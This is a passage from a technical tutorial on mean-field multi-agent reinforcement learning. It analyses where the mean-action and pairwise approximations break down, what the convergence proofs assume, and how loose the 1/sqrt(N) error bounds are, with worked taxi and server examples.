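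There is a better defence of this step. In the example above, $x$ is only ever 0 or 1, and for those two numbers $x^2$ and $x$ are equal. Using $x$ instead gives exactly 1/2 at the mean. More generally, a neighbour with $D$ possible actions gives the pairwise Q-function only $D$ real values, one for each one-hot vector $e_i$. Its values at fractional points such as $(0.25, 0.75)$ correspond to nothing a single neighbour can do, so we may choose them freely. The convenient choice is a straight-line extension:

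$$Q^j(s,a^j,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i\, Q^j(s,a^j,e_i).$$

Substituting $\bar a^j$ for $x$ weights each action's value by the fraction of neighbours taking it, which gives the average over pairs. The second derivatives are all zero, so every remainder is zero too. With discrete actions, then, any loss must come from the pairwise assumption and not from using the mean action, however many neighbours there are. With continuous actions, such as a speed, agents can choose the values in between, and the remainder can be a real error.

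### Two things an average of pairs can't express

Suppose a taxi has broken down, and two neighbouring taxis, A and B, can each stop to help (1) or drive on (0). The last three columns give the stranded driver's Q-value under three assumptions about what help is worth.

| A | B | Share that helps | Each helper adds half | Both are needed | Only A is near enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
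| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When each helper adds half, the Q-value is an average over pairs and the mean action is enough.

When the stranded driver needs both neighbours, perhaps because the car takes two people to push, the value of A's help depends on whether B helps too. This is a three-way effect between the driver and both neighbours. With an average over pairs, the value of one helper must be halfway between the values of none and two, so the closest fit to the four values is −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, which is wrong by 0.25 in every row.

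The algorithm can do better here than its derivation, because a neural network can represent a nonlinear function of the share that helps, one that is 0 at 0, 0 at 0.5 and 1 at 1. In *Pytorch Version for Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, deligentfool's reimplementation of the 2018 paper's battle experiment, the mean action passes through several nonlinear layers, so nothing restricts the Q-function to a sum over pairs.

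But when only A is near enough, the two middle rows have the same share and values of 1 and 0, so any function of the share is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, however large the network. The state may well include the positions of A and B, but the mean action doesn't record which of them stopped. Exact grouping by local state and action would keep this information.

The value in the last column is still a sum over pairs if A and B may have different pairwise functions. The information disappears because the factorisation uses the same function for every neighbour. Later variants relax this restriction. For example, *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives each type of agent its own mean action, and *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights neighbours by their causal influence.

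Yang and colleagues defend the pairwise form on the grounds that it still links any two agents implicitly, through chains of neighbours. Influence can travel this way, but an effect that requires two neighbours to act together still can't be written as a sum of their separate contributions. Pairwise rewards wouldn't guarantee a pairwise Q-function either, because Q also includes future rewards. If an enemy survives one hit but not two, future rewards depend on what two attackers do together, even if each earns its own reward for hitting.

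Averaging actions also requires every agent to act. Shan Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, notes that the mean action is undefined when some agents aren't acting, such as taxis in the middle of a trip. Using their most recent actions instead adds a bias that doesn't vanish as the population grows. Yang proposes replacing the mean action with the distribution of agents over observations, which is defined whether or not they act.

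### Four agents in a diamond

*Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) gives a counterexample to the pairwise assumption. In its model of a company, each employee chooses between "self", "group" and "balance". An employee who chooses "self" earns more, but the company's finances suffer if too many do so. Each employee's reward has an individual part and a group part, and the group part depends on everyone's actions.

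Four employees, whose actions are $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, form a diamond in which each interacts with two others. The total Q-value is then a sum over the four sides:

$$Q(w,x,y,z) = Q_{12}(w,x) + Q_{23}(x,y) + Q_{34}(y,z) + Q_{41}(z,w).$$

He et al. first computed the group reward in each term from only the two employees on that side, as the pairwise assumption suggests. The best joint actions were then (self, group, group, group) and (group, self, self, group), each with a total reward of 12. When they let the group reward in each term depend on all four employees, the best joint action became (self, balance, group, group), with a total reward of 13.

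The loss of 1 in 13 comes from a calculation for a single decision, not a run of mean-field Q-learning, so it doesn't estimate what the algorithm loses in practice. He and colleagues also trained agents with two existing actor-critic methods, comparing versions that used the mean action with versions that used a count of how many agents took each action. They connected the agents in five ways. In all five, the true reward depended on every agent's action, but the mean-field agents averaged only their neighbours' actions.

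| Agents | Action counts | Mean action: all connected | Lattice | Circle | Star | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3,180 | 3,180 | 2,820 | 2,700 | 1,740 | 1,620 |
| 60 | 7,110 | 7,110 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,720 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 11,910 | 11,910 | 9,450 | 9,960 | 6,120 | 6,000 |

The entries are the values of the learned policies. On the tree, mean-field agents lose about half of the attainable value, and increasing the number of agents from 27 to 100 doesn't reduce the loss.

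The column for fully connected agents suggests a different explanation from the one in the diamond calculation. How well the company does depends on whether more agents choose "self" or "group", which is not a sum over pairs. If the pairwise assumption were the limiting factor, the mean-field agents should fall short here too, yet they match the optimum at every size. An average over all agents, together with the number of agents, contains the same information as the counts, and a neural network can learn the rest. On the other graphs, the agents lack information about what happens outside their neighbourhood, which is a serious limitation but separate from the pairwise assumption.

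The mean-field versions needed about 43% fewer training episodes on average. *Reinforcement learning in many-agent settings under partial observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) keeps the idea that only the number of agents taking each action matters, and extends it to agents that can't observe one another's actions perfectly.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues prove that, in a game with finitely many states, mean-field Q-learning converges to the Nash Q-value, the Q-function at a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. Some of their assumptions are standard in reinforcement learning, namely that rewards are bounded, the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, and the agents try every action in every state infinitely often while becoming greedy in the limit.

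A much stronger assumption concerns the stage games. A stage game is the one-shot game that the agents face in a given state, with their current Q-values as payoffs. Each one that comes up in training must have an equilibrium of one of two kinds:

- a global optimum, where every agent receives its highest possible payoff at once
- a saddle point, where no agent gains by deviating alone and no agent loses if the others deviate.

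The game between the two cars at a crossroads has neither an outcome that is best for both drivers nor a saddle point. Each driver would most like to rush while the other yields, so they prefer different outcomes. Neither equilibrium is a saddle point, because the driver who rushes is worse off if the other starts rushing too. The condition must also hold at every update, even as the payoffs change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong constraint, but report that in practice training seems to converge without it.

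The proof also places conflicting requirements on the temperature $T$. To establish that the agents' responses settle on a single mean action, it shows that each round of responses multiplies differences by at most $K/(2T)$, where $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of the Q-function. This factor is below 1 only if $T > K/2$. But the policies become greedy in the limit only if $T$ falls to zero, so for any fixed $K > 0$, $T$ eventually becomes too small for the first requirement. The difficulty is more than technical, because agents rewarded for matching their neighbours can settle on either of two mean actions, all pointing up or all pointing down.

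The proof splits the learning error into the error of ordinary Nash Q-learning and a term proportional to the difference between the mean-field value and the Nash value. Even if all the assumptions hold, the second term still has to vanish. Yang and colleagues infer that it does because the mean action settles, all admissible equilibria have equal values and the agents are similar. None of these conditions measures the effect of replacing $Q^j(s,\mathbf{a})$ with $Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)$, and the proof treats the two as the same function.

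In the stranded taxi example, suppose that only A is near enough to help and that exactly one neighbour stops each time. The driver's entry for a share of 0.5 then averages rewards of 1 and 0. It converges to 0.5 if A stops half of the time and to 0.9 if A stops 90% of the time, but the true Q-values are 1 when A stops and 0 when B stops. The limit also changes whenever A and B change their policies, so the driver has the same problem of a shifting environment that independent learners have.

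### The experiments of 2018

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three problems. Each comparison is informative about learning with many agents, but none measures the approximation error directly.

**Gaussian squeeze.** Each of $N$ agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and together they try to bring the total $x$ close to a target. They maximise

$$G(x) = x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2},$$

which peaks at about 423 when the total is about 445. Yang and colleagues think of the agents as traffic controllers sending cars onto a main road that can become congested. They ran the task with 100, 500 and 1,000 agents, and compared mean-field Q-learning and mean-field actor-critic with four baselines, including independent Q-learning. Every method did well with 100 agents. With 500 and 1,000, both mean-field methods learned the best allocation and all four baselines failed.

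The smallest version is easy even without learning, because random choices average 4.5 and 100 agents acting at random therefore reach a total of about 450, almost exactly the best one. With 500 agents, the random total is about 2,250, where $G$ is practically zero and random exploration gives agents almost no information about whether to raise or lower the total. The mean-field methods' success there is impressive, but it doesn't support the pairwise derivation, because no average over pairs can reproduce the way $G$ rises and then falls as the total grows. However, an agent can work out the total from its own action, the mean action and the number of agents, so a flexible function of the mean action can represent the reward exactly.

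Yang and colleagues tested mean-field Q-learning on the Ising model, treating the 400 spins of a 20 × 20 grid as agents. Without an external field, spin $j$ earns $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k a^j a^k$ over its four nearest neighbours, where each action is +1 (up) or −1 (down) and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the spins want to align. They measured order as the difference between the numbers of up and down spins, divided by the total, and compared it with a standard physics simulation. The learned order closely matched the simulated curve across temperatures, and the spins lost their alignment at a similar temperature, around 1.2. According to the paper, this was the first time reinforcement learning had solved the Ising model without a model of the environment.

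The reward is a sum of pairwise terms, with the same function for every neighbour. It equals $2\lambda a^j$ times the neighbours' average spin, so the mean action determines it exactly. The close match is good evidence for the learning rule, which Yang and colleagues' published code implements as a plain table, but it doesn't show how well the method works when the average leaves something out.

In the hardest test, two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. An agent gets a reward of 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for hitting one, and small penalties for moving, being hit or attacking an empty square. Each of four methods trained against itself for 2,000 rounds, and then the methods played each other for another 2,000. Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning, and mean-field actor-critic beat ordinary actor-critic. But independent Q-learning did far better than mean-field actor-critic,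 so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the use of the mean action. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

In deligentfool's version of the code, the two Q-learning methods use the same network, except that the mean-field one also receives the average action of the agent's whole army at the previous step. The battle therefore tests whether adding this average helps an agent that can otherwise use only what it observes of its teammates' actions. No opponent in the battle receives its teammates' individual actions, and the best possible policy is unknown, so a method could win most matches and still be far from optimal.

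Newer methods have outperformed mean-field Q-learning on versions of all three problems. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) compared methods that learn from recorded data, using 1,000 agents and a scale on which random play scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. With recordings from half-trained agents, an offline form of mean-field Q-learning scored 83.5 on the Ising model, 71.6 on Gaussian squeeze and 62.1 in battles. The paper's own method, which generates whole trajectories for the population, scored 87.9, 83.5 and 75.8. The gap is smallest on the Ising model, where the mean action is an exact summary, and largest in battles, where individual agents' positions matter. Differences in the learning methods could also produce this pattern, and the scores are relative to a trained expert, not to the optimum of the original problem.

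## How far can mean-field values be from the original ones?

For cooperative problems, theorems bound the difference between the mean-field value and the original one, which a tournament between algorithms doesn't measure. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of agents $N$ grows, provided that agents respond smoothly to the population and the discount factor is low enough. However, the constant in front of $1/\sqrt N$ can be so large that the bound is useless for any realistic number of agents.

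### One decision and two servers

Suppose an even number $N$ of agents each toss a fair coin to decide which of two servers to send a job to. Let $\mu$ be the share of jobs on one server. In the mean-field model, $\mu$ is exactly 1/2. With a finite population, it averages 1/2 but has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt N)$, which is 0.05 for a hundred agents. The effect of this variation on the value depends on the shape of the reward around 1/2.

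If each agent's reward is the share of jobs on the other server, the average reward is $2\mu(1-\mu)$, which equals $1/2 - 2(\mu-1/2)^2$. The expected squared deviation of $\mu$ from 1/2 is $1/(4N)$, so the mean-field value of 1/2 is too high by $1/(2N)$. If the reward is instead $-|\mu-1/2|$, which penalizes imbalance, the mean-field value is 0 and the true value is about $-0.4/\sqrt N$. If the reward is 1 for an even split and 0 otherwise, the mean-field value is 1, but a hundred agents split evenly only 8% of the time, so the error is about 0.92.

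| Agents | Error with mixing reward | Error with imbalance penalty | Error with even-split bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.123 | 0.754 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.920 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.013 | 0.975 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.004 | 0.992 |

The mixing reward is flat at its peak, so small deviations barely reduce it. The imbalance penalty has a kink there, so even small deviations reduce the reward in proportion to their size. With the even-split bonus, a single agent can lose the whole reward by switching servers. Its Lipschitz constant therefore grows with $N$, like that of the hospital bonus, and adding agents makes the approximation worse.

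The penalty's Lipschitz constant is 1/2 for any number of agents, so no theorem that assumes only a fixed Lipschitz constant can prove a rate faster than $1/\sqrt N$.

### The theorem for many time steps

Gu and colleagues prove that the same rate holds when agents act repeatedly and their errors can build up. They make the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many local states and actions. The agents are interchangeable, and affect one another only through the distributions of states and actions.
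- All agents follow one policy, which may change over time and respond to the distribution of states. They draw their actions independently given the current states, and their next states are independent given the states and actions.
- Rewards lie between $-M_R$ and $M_R$, and change by at most $L_R$ times the change in the two distributions.
- Transition probabilities change by at most $L_P$ times the change in the two distributions.
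- The policy's action probabilities change by at most $L_\pi$ times the change in the distribution of states.
- The discount factor satisfies $\gamma(1+2L_P)(1+L_\pi) < 1$.

There is then a constant $C$, the same for every $N$ and every such policy, with

$$|V_N(\pi) - V_{\mathrm{MF}}(\pi)| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt N},$$

where both models start from the same distribution. $C$ grows with the number of local states and actions like $\sqrt{|S|} + \sqrt{|A|}$. The values are averages per agent, so the ceiling on the error in a whole fleet's earnings is $C\sqrt N$, which grows with the fleet.

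Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) found a mistake in the original proof while extending the result to several classes of agents in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*. Gu and colleagues corrected the mistake. The last line of the corrected proof still omits a factor of $1+L_\pi$ that appears a few lines earlier, but this affects only the constant.

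### How the proof works

The proof tracks the distance between the finite population's distribution and the mean-field distribution. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) gives the version with the simplest constants.

Suppose that both models have the same distribution at some time and then take one step. In the mean-field model, exactly the expected fraction $p$ of agents takes each action. In the original problem, that fraction is an average over $N$ independent draws, so its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{p/N}$. Adding these up over all actions gives an expected error of at most $\sqrt{|A|/N}$ in the distribution of actions. The agents' next states are also random, which adds a similar error involving $|S|$. Finally, an unusual mix of actions changes everyone's transition probabilities,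 by an amount that depends on $L_P$. Together, the sampling error in the next distribution of states is at most

$$e = \frac{(2+L_P)\big(\sqrt{|S|}+\sqrt{|A|}\big)}{\sqrt N}.$$

From the second step on, the two models also start from different distributions. If the expected distance between them at time $t$ is $d_t$, measured as a sum of absolute differences, then

$$d_{t+1} \le S_P\, d_t + e, \qquad S_P = 1 + 2L_P + L_\pi(1+L_P).$$

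The 1 in $S_P$ accounts for agents that are in the wrong state and may stay there. The term $2L_P$ appears because a different distribution of states changes the transition probabilities both directly and through the resulting actions. The last term accounts for agents that change their behaviour because they see a different distribution.

Since $d_0 = 0$, repeating the inequality gives

$$d_t \le e\,(1 + S_P + \dots + S_P^{t-1}) = e\,\frac{S_P^t-1}{S_P-1}.$$

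With $S_P = 1.1$, the multiplier on $e$ reaches 1,164 after 50 steps. It would be 50 if old errors merely persisted.

The last step turns distances into rewards. The difference in average reward at time $t$ is at most $S_R d_t$, with $S_R = M_R + 2L_R + L_\pi(M_R+L_R)$, plus a sampling error of $(M_R + L_R\sqrt{|A|})/\sqrt N$. Weighting each difference by $\gamma^t$ and adding them up gives the bound of Mondal and colleagues:

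$$|V_N(\pi) - V_{\mathrm{MF}}(\pi)| \le \frac{M_R + L_R\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt N} + S_R\, e\cdot\frac{1}{S_P-1}\Big[\frac{1}{1-\gamma S_P} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big].$$

The error bound holds whenever $\gamma S_P < 1$. At each step, the possible error is multiplied by $S_P$ and its weight by $\gamma$, so the discounted sum of errors is finite only under this condition.

We can check the bound on the two servers. With a single decision, $\gamma = 0$ and only the first term remains. The imbalance penalty has $M_R = L_R = 1/2$ and there are two actions, so the bound is $1.21/\sqrt N$. This is about three times the true error of $0.40/\sqrt N$, which is quite good for a general theorem. The bound becomes much looser over many steps.

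### How large the constant becomes

The factor that multiplies $S_R\,e$ simplifies to

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma S_P)}.$$

It is very sensitive to both the discount factor and the growth factor $S_P$:

| $S_P$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 90 | 9,900 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 | 164 | no bound |
| 1.10 | 2.2 | 900 | no bound |
| 1.50 | 4.0 | no bound | no bound |

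With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound holds only if $S_P$ is below 1.11. Even if the policy ignores the distribution, so that $L_\pi = 0$, this requires $L_P$ to be below 0.056.

In the taxi town from earlier, rewards and transitions depend on the other taxis' locations but not on their actions. For such problems, Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2023) prove a sharper bound in *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with a growth factor of only $1 + L_P + L_\pi$. The taxi town has $L_P = 1/2$, so this factor is still at least 1.5. The theorem therefore requires $\gamma < 2/3$ and does not apply at $\gamma = 0.9$.

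The true error in this example is small, and we can calculate it exactly. After the planner moves half of the central taxis in one step, as before, the reward falls short of 0.36 by the squared deviation of the central share from 0.4, which is $0.2/N$ on average. Over all later steps, the discounted shortfall adds up to $1.8/N$. With ten taxis, each earns 3.26 instead of the 3.44 that the mean-field model predicts, and with a thousand taxis the error is 0.0018.

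The theorem does apply if traffic is much lighter and a taxi arrives with probability $1 - m/20$, where $m$ is the share in the centre. The growth factor is then 1.05 for a rule that ignores the distribution, and the sharper bound is about $704/\sqrt N$. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 10, so the bound is uninformative until the fleet has about 5,000 taxis. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take 50 million. If the planner again moves half of the central taxis in one step, the true error is still $1.8/N$, so 20 taxis are enough. The bound is much looser than this case needs, though some slack is unavoidable because the same constants have to cover the worst policy and the worst problem.

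Part of it comes from how $S_P$ treats feedback. Suppose the planner in the original town watches the central share and always chooses the rule that brings it back to 0.4 on average. This works in one step from any share up to 0.89, so deviations don't persist and the true growth factor is zero in that range. But the rule has to change sharply with the distribution ($L_\pi$ is about 3.1), so the formula gives a growth factor of 4.6 and the theorem requires $\gamma < 0.22$. A policy that corrects errors gets a worse guarantee than one that ignores them because $S_P$ adds up the absolute sizes of all the effects, even when they cancel.

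A 2026 theorem by Yang avoids some of this in the competitive setting. It replaces the 1 in the growth factor with a contraction coefficient $\rho_P$, which measures how much two agents' next states can differ when they start in different places. If every agent acts at each step and $\rho_P + L_P < 1$, no agent can gain more than $C/\sqrt N$ by deviating from the mean-field equilibrium. This suits problems in which an agent's starting state soon stops affecting its later states. The theorem doesn't help with taxis that mostly stay put, because their $\rho_P$ is close to 1.

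When $\gamma S_P$ is above 1, the sum in the proof diverges, but the true error stays bounded because the rewards in the two models never differ by more than $2M_R$ at any step. Using this cap for late steps and the growing bound for early ones gives an error bound of order $N^{-\theta/2}$, where $\theta = \ln(1/\gamma)/\ln S_P$. In the taxi town with a growth factor of 1.5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\theta$ is 0.26, so halving the bound takes about 200 times as many taxis. *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (2026) also has a rate with an exponent between 0 and 1, equal to the Hölder regularity of the value function, which describes how sharply the value can respond to a very small change in the distribution.

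Small populations are the least favourable case. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that most multi-agent benchmarks have between 2 and 25 agents. It adds that the corresponding guarantee for mean-field games is vacuous at these sizes, because it allows a gain from deviating about as large as the whole range of payoffs. Before multiplying by any constant, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.71 for two agents and 0.2 for 25.

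### From values to action-values

Learners often work with Q-functions, and the theorem's bound on values also covers the difference between the two Q-functions at $(\mu,h)$, where $h$ is a fixed decision rule. The population-level $Q^\pi(\mu,h)$ is the value of the policy sequence $(h,\pi,\pi,\dots)$, and the theorem allows policies that change over time. Since $h$ doesn't depend on the distribution, it can't violate the condition on $L_\pi$.

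In the original problem, a Q-function usually takes a joint action, so every agent's current action is known. Gu and colleagues compare it with the mean-field Q-function at the decision rule that matches what the agents actually do. For example, if three of the eight taxis in the centre set off, the matching rule has central taxis set off with probability 3/8. This removes some of the error, because no current action is random and the immediate rewards are therefore equal in the two models. Later states and actions are still random. Gu and colleagues bound the difference between the optimal Q-functions by another constant times $1/\sqrt N$, assuming that the best policies in both models satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

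In the two-server example, suppose the joint action sends exactly 50 of 100 jobs to each server. The mean-field model then gives the correct reward in all three versions, including the one with the even-split bonus. If the agents toss coins instead, the matching decision rule is the same, but the error with the bonus is 0.92. Anyone stating an error bound for "the Q-function" therefore has to specify whether the agents' actions are already fixed or still to be drawn.

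Neither bound is precise enough to guide a single agent. If one taxi in a large fleet of $N$ changes its action, the average value changes by an amount of order $1/N$, while the error bound is of order $1/\sqrt N$. For a fleet of 10,000, these are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The guarantee is useful for comparing decision rules that move a sizeable share of the fleet, but it can't establish whether a particular taxi should set off.

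### An accurate value and a good policy

Even if the mean-field model predicts one policy's value to within 0.01, the best policy in that model may still perform poorly in the original problem.

For example, suppose a hundred agents receive a reward of 1 if they split evenly between the two servers, 0.5 if they all choose server one, and 0 otherwise. Sending everyone to server one is worth 0.5 in both models, so the mean-field value of that policy is exact. But the mean-field model assigns a value of 1 to having each agent choose a server by coin toss, so a planner who relies on this model will choose coin tossing. The agents then receive 0.08 on average, which is 0.42 less than if they had all chosen server one.

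Errors in value can also be harmless. With the imbalance penalty, the mean-field value of tossing fair coins is off by 0.04, but tossing fair coins is still the best rule that all hundred agents can share.

To guarantee a good policy, we need a bound on the approximation error that holds for every candidate policy. Suppose no policy's value differs between the models by more than $G$, and a learner gets within $\epsilon$ of the best mean-field value. Then, by the three-part split from the beginning, the suboptimality gap is at most $2G + \epsilon$. Mondal and colleagues use a similar split. The theorem of Gu and colleagues gives such a $G$, because its constant is the same for all the policies it covers.

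However, it covers only policies that all agents share and that meet the Lipschitz condition, and "best" means the best of these. Giving agents separate instructions can do better, as with the two agents who had to choose different locations. A dispatcher can assign 50 jobs to each server and incur no imbalance penalty, while the best shared rule incurs a penalty of 0.04. So the shared rule's suboptimality gap is zero among shared policies but 0.04 in the original problem.

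### Budgets

Many planning problems also have a constraint, such as a limit on fuel or repairs. The theorem for rewards is not enough for these problems, because a policy that just meets the limit with an infinite population may exceed it with fifty agents. A policy that meets the limit with a real fleet may also slightly exceed it in the mean-field model.

The 2024 paper by Mondal and colleagues keeps the cost in the original problem within its limit by using a stricter limit in the mean-field problem. The error bound for rewards also applies to costs, with the cost's own constants. Call the cost bound $G_C$. If the discounted cost must not exceed 5 and $G_C$ is 0.2, the planner solves the mean-field problem with a limit of 4.8. The resulting policy has a cost of at most 4.8 in the mean-field model and therefore at most 5 in the original problem.

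The margin also reduces the reward. To bound the reduction, Mondal and colleagues compare the mean-field problem, which has a limit of 4.8, with two versions of the original problem, which have limits of 4.6 and 5. Every policy that meets the limit of 4.6 with real agents also meets 4.8 in the mean-field model, and every policy that meets 4.8 in the mean-field model also meets 5 with real agents. The best mean-field reward therefore lies between the best rewards in the two original problems, up to an error of $G_R$.

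These can't be far apart, because loosening a budget has diminishing returns. Suppose some policy could stay under the limit by a larger amount $\zeta_0$. Tightening the limit by $2G_C$ then costs at most a fraction $2G_C/\zeta_0$ of what tightening it by $\zeta_0$ would cost, which is at most $2M_R/(1-\gamma)$. The policy from the mean-field problem therefore meets the original budget and loses at most

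$$2G_R + \frac{4M_R}{\zeta_0(1-\gamma)}\,G_C.$$

With $M_R = \zeta_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the multiplier on $G_C$ is 40. The argument also requires $2G_C < \zeta_0$. The bounds that give $G_C$ are often in the hundreds before they are divided by $\sqrt N$, so meeting this condition can require a very large population.

### Weather and other shared conditions

The proof relies on averaging many independent draws, but a shared condition such as the weather makes agents' movements depend on one another. *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* (2022) treats a closely related problem with noise common to all agents. Mondal and colleagues, who attribute the paper to Motte and Pham, say it covers only sequences of actions, not policies that respond to the current state.

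Their 2023 paper adds a global state that all agents observe. Given this state and everyone's local states and actions, the agents' next local states are still independent. The proof compares the two models separately for each possible history of the global state, so the averaging argument still works within each history. The population may also influence the global state, as when heavy traffic makes a road closure more likely. A constant $L_G$ limits how strongly the global state's probabilities respond to the population.

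The resulting error is again at most a constant times $(\sqrt{|S|}+\sqrt{|A|})/\sqrt N$, and this bound does not depend on the number of possible global states. If the population has no influence on the global state, $L_G$ is zero and the bound is the same as the one without a global state. Rain in the taxi town, for example, adds nothing to the bound as long as the mean-field model keeps the rain random.

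The extension covers only dependence that comes through a state every agent observes. Mondal and colleagues give the example of two ride-hailing vehicles whose pickup areas overlap, so their local states may not evolve independently. Competing for the same passenger links those two vehicles directly, and conditioning on a shared state such as the weather doesn't remove that link.

### What simulations measure

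Because the bounds are loose, simulations are a better guide to the size of the error in a given problem. A 2024 paper by Mondal and colleagues simulates firms that make the same product, each at one of ten quality levels. At each step a firm can pay to improve its quality, which is harder when the average quality is high. Firms earn more for high quality but less when the average is high, and their discounted spending may not exceed 5. Mondal and colleagues computed a policy in the mean-field model with $\gamma = 0.9$ and ran it with different numbers of firms. The relative error in the value fell as the number of firms grew, and spending stayed within the limit.

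The theorem doesn't apply to this experiment. When a firm at level 0 invests, its next level is equally likely to be any of 0 to 8 if the other firms are all at level 0, but it is certain to stay at 0 if they are all at level 9. $L_P$ is therefore at least 8/9, and even the sharper growth factor is at least 1.89, so the theorem's condition requires $\gamma$ below 0.53. The experiment is encouraging because the approximation works outside the range the proof covers, but it doesn't test the bound.

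Gu and colleagues tested their mean-field Q-learning method with 5 to 100 computers that send data over a shared link and lose packets when they send too much. They used $\gamma = 0.5$ and measured rewards with the actual, finite number of senders. With more than 40 senders, the mean-field policy beat three other methods. With fewer than 35, Deep PPQ, which doesn't use a mean-field model, did best, but it got worse as senders were added. The results depend on how well each method learns as well as on the approximation error, but they suggest that with a few dozen agents, a simpler model can help more than its error hurts.

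The most direct measurement is in Yang's 2026 paper on mean-field learning without synchrony. In its resource selection game, agents arrive one at a time and each permanently chooses one of five resources. An agent's reward is the resource's base value, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, minus the square of the share of agents already using that resource. Yang trained a policy and compared how the population's distribution changed over time in the mean-field model and in simulations of up to 2,000 agents.

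| Agents | Prediction error | Agents | Standard deviation of average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.019 | 10 | 0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.003 | 2,000 | 0.001 |

The prediction error is the sum of absolute differences between predicted and simulated shares. It fell by a factor of about 6.3 while the population grew 40-fold, which matches the $1/\sqrt N$ rate almost exactly. The error is also small in absolute terms. It is lower than if 50 agents chose among the five resources independently and with equal probability, in which case their final shares would differ from the expected ones by about 0.23 in total. One likely reason is that agents who arrive later see the current distribution and can compensate for earlier imbalances, whereas the general bound treats this kind of feedback as a source of error.

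However, these errors in the distribution and fluctuations in the reward are not the same as the difference between the two models' values. As the two servers show, the same deviation of a few percentage points can barely reduce the reward or eliminate nearly all of it. The game is also an easy case in one respect, because each agent acts only once, so an agent that ends up in the wrong place cannot spread the error through later moves.

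## When does the error stay large despite many agents?

The bounds for cooperative problems stop applying once errors in the distribution can grow faster than discounting shrinks their weight. That could be a weakness of the proofs, since the true error in the taxi town is tiny even where the theorem doesn't apply. In some mean-field games, though, the error itself can stay large even with many agents. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) constructs games in which the number of agents needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the number of time steps.

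### What one agent can gain by deviating

Their measure of error is exploitability, the most an agent can gain by changing its own policy while all the others keep theirs:

$$\mathcal{E}^i(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J^i(\pi',\pi^{-i}) - J^i(\pi).$$

Here $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward and $\pi^{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium and at most $\epsilon$ at an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Suppose a very large taxi fleet is at the planner's best split. A driver in the outskirts earns 2.0 in total by staying there and about 5.5 by repeatedly setting off until they arrive, so this driver's exploitability is about 3.5.

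Yardim and colleagues take the equilibrium policy of the infinite-population game, give it to $N$ real agents and ask how exploitable they are. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the distribution of states. The important constant is $L$, the Lipschitz constant of the map from one distribution to the next. If two populations follow the same policy and their distributions differ by $d$, they differ by at most $Ld$ one step later. For a game of $H$ steps, exploitability is at most of order

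$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L},$$

or $H^3/\sqrt N$ when $L = 1$.

The factor $H^3$ comes from adding up errors three times. Each step adds a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt N$, so after $h$ steps the population can be off by $h/\sqrt N$. A deviating agent's transition probabilities depend on the population, so the distribution of its own state can be off by about $h^2/\sqrt N$. Summing over all steps gives $H^3/\sqrt N$. If $L$ is below 1, earlier errors shrink and the bound grows only like $H^2$. If $L$ is above 1, the factor $L^H$ dominates the bound.

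Yardim and colleagues also study stationary games, which go on forever with discount factor $\gamma$. An equilibrium in these games is a policy together with a single distribution that the policy keeps constant. If $L \le 1$ for every policy, exploitability is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$. Even in this favourable case, the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ is uninformative below about 100 million agents (ignoring constants), because the numerator is a million and no agent's total discounted reward can exceed 100.

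### A population that tips

To find out whether the factor $L^H$ is avoidable, Yardim and colleagues built a game with six states and two actions. At every even time step, each agent is on the left or the right and picks action A or B. It spends the next step in one of four states that record its side and its action, and collects its reward there. Then it moves to the left with probability

$$\omega(x) = \tfrac12 + 8\big(x-\tfrac12\big),$$

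cut off at 0 and 1, where $x$ is the share of agents that were on the left. Otherwise it moves to the right.

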